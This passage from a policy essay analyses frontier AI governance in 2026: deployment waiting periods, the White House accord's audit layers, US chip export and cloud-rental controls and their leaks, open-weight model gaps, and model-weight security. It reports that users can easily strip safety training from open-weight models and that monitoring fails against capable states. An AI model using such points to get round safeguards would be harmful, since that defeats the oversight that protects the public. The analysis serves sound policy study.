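| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later (Lifland) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain that the wait has a limited effect because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On their figures, a 60-day wait would buy about a third of a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this debate, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment. Häggström finds the 14-day commitment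 badly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Common rules and outside audits

Caution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to be cautious too. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. But he notes that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

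Outside audits could give rivals some reason to trust that a company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check those commitments and examine training methods as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator could also catch an honest miscount or a test result that staff had interpreted too optimistically.

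Part of the penalty would remain because American law does not bind developers in China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. They could delay briefly without falling behind, but Lifland considers a delay of many years necessary, so he thinks an international agreement is probably needed.

Common rules also leave the rivals as closely matched as before. In the invented example, a law that made both companies do the safety work but let them choose their release dates would still lead to the 10 percent outcome. To prevent it, the law would have to limit how much risk a developer may take or how soon it may deploy. Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous models would limit risk, but officials would need to judge how risky each model is, and Lifland expects those judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is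 so immature. His group prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Officials could apply such a cap without agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is, but they would need a better check on compute than the developers' own reports.

### The White House Accord

The United States has tried a voluntary version of common rules and outside audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

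- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

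The accord improves on a simple compute threshold in some ways. The accord covers training as well as release, so a company should be monitoring a model before anyone outside can use it. The outside auditor adds a check on self-reporting. The leading American companies all made the same promises, so each can take these precautions with less fear that the others will not.

But the promises have no legal force. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that fell behind could weaken its controls without paying a fine, and competitors that did not sign have promised nothing. The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

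In early December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four goals that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls central to the accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors are supposed to apply. Because each company hires its own auditor, the auditor may also hesitate to deliver a verdict that could lose it the contract.

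The four layers set no maximum level of risk and no minimum time between training a model and using it. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls worked as designed even if the company released its models as fast as before, which is the dangerous behaviour in the race model. The government could give the audits more force by making access to advanced chips depend on passing them. Nvidia, which sells most of those chips, signed the accord but did not commit to refusing customers who fail an audit.

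## How chip export and cloud access controls work and where they leak

The United States already attaches conditions to sales of advanced chips abroad, but most concern who the buyer is and where the chips will go rather than how carefully the buyer develops AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. On November 19, 2026, it extended the restrictions to data centres in other countries that rent such chips to Chinese companies.

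### How an export control works

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan receives an order for 1,000 H100s from a company in Malaysia. Before shipping, it must determine whether it needs a US licence. American law applies even though the seller, the buyer and the factory are all in Asia, because BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this authority covers advanced computing products shipped to any destination.

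The seller starts with the chip. BIS sorts controlled products into numbered categories, and advanced AI chips belong to category 3A090. A chip's classification depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives almost the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from seeming more powerful just because it works with shorter numbers. The strictest part of the category begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Some slower chips also qualify because their performance is high for their area.

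The seller then considers the destination. The tightest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea. If the Malaysian company has a Chinese parent, the seller needs the same kind of licence as it would for a customer in China. The intended use can also create a licence requirement, for example when a data centre plans to serve Chinese customers.

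Many of these duties depend on the seller's "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. A seller who deliberately ignores warning signs still counts as knowing. But controls that depend on the seller's knowledge are weaker against a buyer who convincingly hides its owners or plans.

If the order needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. For the most sensitive sales, BIS starts from a presumption of denial that the applicant has to overcome. For others, it decides case by case.

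### The changes from 2022 to early 2026

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making semiconductors. They applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed from the test and relied on TPP and performance density, which brought the H800 under control. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS meant to close loopholes and limit China's ability to make such chips itself. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply companies anywhere in the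 world whose ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP below the new limit. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes the H20 as less efficient than other chips for training but more efficient for running models. Running a language model depends heavily on the speed of a chip's memory, which TPP does not measure.

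In December 2024, BIS began to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, separately from the chips themselves. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that every memory stack then in production exceeded BIS's limit. The restriction makes it harder for Chinese companies to build good AI chips of their own, even if they can manufacture the processors.

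The Biden administration went much further in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on the parameters of some advanced closed models. Buyers in 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could avoid the licence requirement in many cases. According to JD Supra, some of them had to certify that they would not pass the computing power to anyone outside the group, even by renting it out. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

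Most other countries had a fixed allocation of TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP were exempt, and that the White House equated this limit to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which matches the H100.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, complained to BIS that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. It called the rule "poorly calibrated" and a risk to American leadership (SIA, 2025). Allied governments also protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it for another 18 months.

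Meanwhile, BIS relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Sellers must accept a 50 percent cap on volume, check their customers and have the chips tested. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre company Introl, lists Nvidia's H200 among the chips covered. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory.

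### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one in another country. The chip stayed there, and only the results of the computation crossed the border. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

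BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts cloud rental by controlling the chips that make it possible, without declaring the rental itself an export. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to any data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

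The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. As Morrison Foerster explain, linked data centres are networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they operate as one. An operator therefore has to add up the computing power across all its linked sites.

A change of use can also require a licence. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later uses them to serve Chinese companies above the limit, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain one. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements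 could be challenged.

The other main change is that exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whatever the buyer's intended use. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporters file regular reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

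### What 12 million TPP can do

At 15,832 TPP each, the limit corresponds to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 of them perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second:

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17

At that rate, a large training run would take a very long time:

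| Training run | Compute | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | About 1 year |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 4 years |
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 FLOP | More than 10 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | More than 50 years |

No company could compete at the frontier with four-year training runs, so the limit should prevent a Chinese developer from training a frontier model from scratch on a rented cluster of this size. It does much less to prevent fine-tuning or running existing models. Fine-tuning typically takes around 1 percent of a model's pre-training compute, so a company could fine-tune Llama 3.1-405B on 758 H100s in about two weeks. If one copy of a frontier model needs a few dozen chips, the same cluster could run 20 or 30 copies at once.

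BIS says the rule prevents the use of enough data-centre computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The claim is convincing for training, but for running models it holds only for large services, since a military research group or a team of hackers might need far fewer than 30 copies of a model.

The limit is on total computing power, so half as many chips would reach it if each had twice the H100's TPP. But it will become less restrictive as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that would take ten years to train on this cluster today would take about one year after two years of progress.

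### Chips that reached China anyway

Prosecutions give the firmest evidence of smuggling, but they account for only a small fraction of the estimated total. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that would be about 4,700 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 is about 140 times larger. Either the authorities have found only a small share of the trade or the estimate is much too high.

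*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, before allowing for cooling and other equipment. The real number of chips is probably different because newer ones draw more power, and each also does more work. SemiAnalysis's estimate covers a longer period than Epoch AI's.

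Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap is less suspicious than it sounds because China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records the first country it ships them to. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can export freely.

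Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and SemiAnalysis thinks only AI servers could explain values that high. It values the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of the expensive shipments could have been legal, since BIS began considering licences for chips such as the H200 that January. Outsiders also cannot check all of SemiAnalysis's conclusions, because it sells the detailed data behind them. But Epoch AI also estimates that very large numbers of chips have got past the controls, which suggests the problem is more than a few isolated crimes.

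American officials suspect Megaspeed of Singapore of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information puts Nvidia chip sales to China connected with the affair at more than $7 billion. These are allegations, and the first figure covers all the reported deals, not just sales to China. The smaller figure is more than 40 times the value of the smuggling that the Justice Department announced.

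### Overseas subsidiaries and rented chips

Several Chinese companies have also obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries they set up in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The rule on ultimate parents had required a licence for such sales since November 2023. But the AI Diffusion Rule had moved parts of the older controls to a different section of the regulations, and when the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some sellers wondered whether the older controls still applied.

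In late May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington. It argued that the United States had accidentally removed its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the best chips. BIS responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that selling these chips to Chinese companies required a licence. BIS maintains that it enforced the requirement throughout, but Bloomberg reported that some officials privately disagreed.

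Officials disagreed about whether this control had applied, even though its purpose was simple. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the guidance also let genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using, until further notice, chips they had already installed.

In September 2025, BIS extended some of its restrictions on named companies to their subsidiaries, but a Federal Register (2025) notice suspended the change from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026.

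Renting chips, unlike smuggling them, was usually legal. It may also be harder to measure, since no shipment to China appears in trade statistics. Nvidia seems to have started limiting rentals shortly before the government did. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. This increase suggests that the controls make chips scarce in China, even though they don't stop the trade.

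The November rule had quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) lists Dell and Supermicro among the companies affected. Nanos and colleagues add that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The pause in deliveries also hurts legitimate customers, and it may not last once sellers learn how to get licences.

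The rule also leaves a large gap in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The new control covers chips that someone exports or transfers in a foreign country, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. They also believe that more chips reach China by re-export from the United States than from any other source. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl, but in December 2026 Nanos and colleagues still described it as forthcoming legislation.

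### The effect on China's supply of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that China has received about a tenth of the AI compute added since 2022, far less than the United States. The controls are probably part of the reason, but American companies also spend more on data centres, so China might have had less compute even without them. If China held about a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of its supply. Better enforcement could therefore have reduced that supply substantially.

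China's own chip industry has not filled the gap. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei called Huawei's Ascend chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's best and doubted that China could make enough of them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Neither man is neutral, since both support the controls and Kessler was defending his agency's work. His estimate also covers only 2025. But even if Huawei made all 200,000 chips and each matched an H100, the total would be less than a third of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of that year.

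Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, and BIS is trying to keep Chinese designers from getting around this weakness by using foreign factories. Under the existing rules, a factory that makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS has not approved must presume that the chip is controlled. The November rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome this presumption if they or their parent companies are based in countries to which exports require a licence. Together with the restrictions on memory and manufacturing equipment, the rule makes China rely more on its own factories.

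The controls could also encourage China to improve those factories sooner. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use a worse domestic one, so blocking those sales gives Huawei guaranteed customers. This is a drawback of the policy, although China wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and might have subsidised it anyway. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures after BIS released the November rule.

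Chinese developers have themselves complained about chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek did not depend on outside money, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem to investors.

### What DeepSeek showed

Six months later DeepSeek released two models that made it seem that the shortage hardly mattered. DeepSeek-V3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models on some tasks, and the company said it cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's first one. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Critics of the controls concluded that China could build frontier AI without many advanced chips, or even that scarcity had forced its engineers to become more efficient.

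Amodei disagreed, arguing that the $6 million covered one training run and that DeepSeek had spent far more overall. It reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American developers had only two to three times as many. He also thought V3's low cost was on trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so its training cost should have been about eight times lower than theirs (4 × 2).

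The 50,000 chips were reportedly a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei saw this as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. The H800s had probably arrived before BIS banned them, the H20s were still legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled. But Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls.

Amodei's argument is strong against the idea that chips no longer matter, since developers with more chips can use the same efficiency gains. It is weaker as a defence of the controls, because if DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as its American rivals, the controls had not yet restricted it much. Amodei himself denies that DeepSeek was substantially more constrained than those rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint. Both could be right if every developer wants more chips than it can get.

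Amodei also predicted that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade exceeded $10 billion in 2026 alone, and their figure of 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. If they are right, Amodei greatly underestimated the leaks. But he said that only "well-enforced" controls would work, so he could reply that the government enforced them badly.

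The gap between American and Chinese models is another rough test of the controls. In early 2025 Amodei described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In late 2026 he put the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The lead has therefore not clearly grown under the controls, though he had expected them to widen the gap in chips. Nobody can know whether China would have caught up without them. Distillation could also have kept Chinese models close to American ones despite a serious shortage of chips.

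Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits if its rivals have fewer chips, so Amodei's view deserves some caution. Nvidia has the opposite interest because export controls reduce its sales.

### Permitted buyers and safeguards

Even a perfect export control would affect safety only by changing who can build advanced AI. BIS wants to deny computing power to countries that might use it for weapons, spying or cyberattacks. This could reduce the risk from those governments. A larger American lead might also give American developers more time to be careful, though the controls don't require them to use it that way.

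Under the new rule, a company headquartered in California could obtain 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, even if it had never tested a model for dangerous abilities, as long as the exporter filed its reports. A company with a Chinese parent would need a licence for the same chips, however thoroughly it tested its models. The rule treats the two differently because of their nationality, which is relevant to military risk but is weak evidence of whether their models will behave safely.

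The conditions in the January 2026 policy on China have the same limitation, because they let an approved buyer train any model. The required testing covers the chips' performance, and the customer checks are meant to keep the chips from prohibited users.

A control can even make an excluded developer less careful. A company that cannot get enough chips has to choose between using the ones it has for safety tests and using them to catch up with its rivals. It also cannot earn access by behaving well, because it is excluded for its nationality. But a developer with too few chips to build a dangerous model doesn't need the safeguards that such a model would require.

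### Making access depend on safeguards

The government could instead offer chips to buyers who accept certain safeguards, and it has tried this with security safeguards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a scheme from October 2024 that let BIS approve foreign data centres in advance. Approved operators had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, but could then receive shipments under a general authorisation instead of seeking a licence for each one.

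The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended this bargain to much of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that buyers and countries willing to accept "safety and security mitigations" would have received large clusters. According to BIS guidance, an approved company would have received its own allocation of computing power in a country. Its chips would no longer have counted against the national total, so both the company and its host government would have gained from the approval.

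These schemes focused on protecting chips and model parameters from theft or misuse, but did not require developers to find out whether their models were dangerous. A government could require this, for example by granting access only to developers who let an independent evaluator test their models and who fix serious problems before release. It could renew the approval each year and suspend deliveries if a developer stopped cooperating.

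The threat of losing future chip deliveries would be powerful while the supply of computing power grows quickly. If the world's total increases 2.6-fold in a year, the share held by a developer that receives no new chips falls by about 62 percent. Cloud providers have even more control, because they can end a customer's service at once. Chips already sold are hard to take back, although location checks might show whether the customer had moved them.

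Such a scheme would face a legal obstacle in the United States, where most of the leading developers work. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia for an American developer, the sale is not an export, so BIS does not license it. A scheme that used only export licences would therefore impose safeguards on a university in Brazil but not on the companies with the most advanced models. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make domestic access conditional on safeguards.

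Conditional access would also let officials reject a foreign developer for commercial or political reasons and call the decision a safety measure. Foreign governments might prefer Chinese chips without conditions, even if they were slower. The failure of the Diffusion Rule suggests that allies and the chip industry would resist a complicated worldwide system, especially one they had not helped to design.

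The choice is hardest with China. BIS now reviews some applications involving Chinese customers case by case, so it could in theory ask those customers to accept independent testing in return for computing power. This would give Chinese developers a reason to adopt safeguards, which the present controls do not. But the computing power could also help China's armed forces, and a well-tested model might serve them better than a badly tested one. A government that considers military use the greater danger will refuse to supply the chips, however careful the customer is. The customer could also refuse the conditions if it expected to get enough chips from smugglers or Huawei.

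## Why controls may miss actors who intend to evade them

Someone who wants to use AI to hurt people may never train a large model or buy many chips. Whether rules on compute reach a malicious actor depends on how much compute that actor needs, and a ransomware gang needs much less than a government.

### What malicious actors need

A criminal or terrorist group needs a capable model and enough chips to run it, but it does not need to train one. Suppose running one copy of a frontier model takes 32 H100s, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate of a few dozen chips. That is about 4 percent of the computing power at which the November 2026 export rule begins to restrict rentals to Chinese companies. A limit low enough to cover such a small customer would also cover many ordinary businesses.

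A group planning an attack often needs more than a model. Making a pathogen also takes materials and laboratory skill, which give the authorities other chances to intervene. A cyberattack takes little more than a model and an internet connection, so preventing one depends much more on controlling who can get the model.

A hostile state could use a downloaded model for spying, but it would need many chips to do so on a large scale. It would have to train its own models if it wanted to get ahead of its rivals. Such a state has resources that criminals lack, including an intelligence service and the money to build a chip industry.

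| Actor | What it needs | What a rule on compute can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal or terrorist group | A capable model and a few dozen chips, or fewer | The developer that trained the model |
| Hostile state | A capable model, many chips to run it, and often its own training runs | The state's chip supply; the security of foreign developers |
| Company avoiding the law | A large training run | The training run, if regulators can find it |

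### Downloading a finished model

A developer can train a model above a threshold, meet every legal duty and then publish the parameters. People who download the model have not trained anything, so no threshold applies to them. If they fine-tune it, they will normally use far less computing power than the level at which the EU would treat them as providers.

Publishing a model's parameters also removes most of the safeguards that its developer could otherwise use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the parameters can often undo this training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's hacking tests of recent open-weight models.

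CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models.

Some capable open-weight models never reach a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and Grok 4 scored 147, although Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train. The scores are too close to rank the two models, and the compute figure for Grok 4 is a rough estimate. Even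 so, a regulator relying on compute alone would have examined Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, a model of similar ability that anyone could download six months after Grok 4's release.

Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a developer from publishing a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington considered banning open-weight models that summer but decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for checking the hacking abilities of certain closed models did not cover open ones as of August.

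### A developer that cut its model's hacking skills

Moonshot's more recent Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company tried to make the model safer by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Unlike monitoring, this kind of safeguard stays with the model after someone downloads it.

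On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent. The extra training added about 57 percentage points and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them, so the released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. The scores do not show whether users could restore the missing skills by training the model further.

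In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, the export controls failed to stop a developer that then released its model for anyone to use. Open release makes each failure of the controls more serious, because criminals can use a model developed with smuggled chips without obtaining those chips themselves.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which allows comparisons between models of different periods, and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days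 earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. It scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

Other measures give longer gaps, especially for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index that covers only cyber abilities. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

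| Measure | Open-weight models | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, 2026 (Mozilla) | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
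| Cyber tests, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 (forum post) | Best available | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 (forum post) | Best available | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like those in public tests. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap between open-weight models and the best existing models is therefore probably larger than the gap he measures.

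It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its later figure suggests that open-weight models are catching up. But according to the forum post, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. Raschka estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, about twice the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

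Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that open-weight models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. A malicious user can then use those capabilities without data-centre chips, so controls on such chips no longer restrict access to them.

### Stealing a model

Someone who breaks into a developer's systems and copies a closed model's parameters gets the model without having to train it.

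The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security according to how capable an attacker each could resist. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, places frontier companies at roughly the third level, where defences are meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not the intelligence services of a major state. The analysis also mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

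Former officials told the US House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Spies can also steal insights about algorithms, which are harder to protect than model parameters because they are spread around an organisation, according to a follow-up report by RAND. A state that steals a better training method can get more from the chips it already has, which weakens chip controls. American agencies have also warned about Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

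Threshold laws can do more against theft than against downloading, because they can require developers to secure their models, as the EU's law already does. This security makes theft harder even though the thief ignores the law, and how much harder depends on the standard. Requiring RAND's third security level would mostly hold companies to what they already do, while requiring them to resist theft by a major state would be far more expensive.

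Chip controls also retain some value after a model is stolen. A state with a stolen model still needs chips to run many copies of it, and would have to steal again or train its own when better models came out.

### What controls can still achieve

Controls can make evasion slower, more expensive and easier to expose, even if they don't stop it altogether. Smugglers charge more for chips than legal sellers do. A developer that hides a large training run needs many staff and suppliers, any of whom might report it. A malicious actor that relies on someone else's open-weight model has to wait for one with the abilities it wants.

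For a time, the most capable models may stay with a few identifiable organisations. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Anyone who wants to misuse one of those closed models has to go through the developer or a cloud company, which can watch for suspicious activity and close the account.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI systems in use. Companies already operate the basic technology for fifteen of them. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill, as is the case with many criminals who use commercial services. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Controls that keep the best models on commercial platforms are therefore much more useful against criminals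 than against states.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from compute controls. Companies also keep models closed for commercial reasons, and a developer might fall behind for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its open-weight model is about three months behind Moonshot's.

### Using the delay

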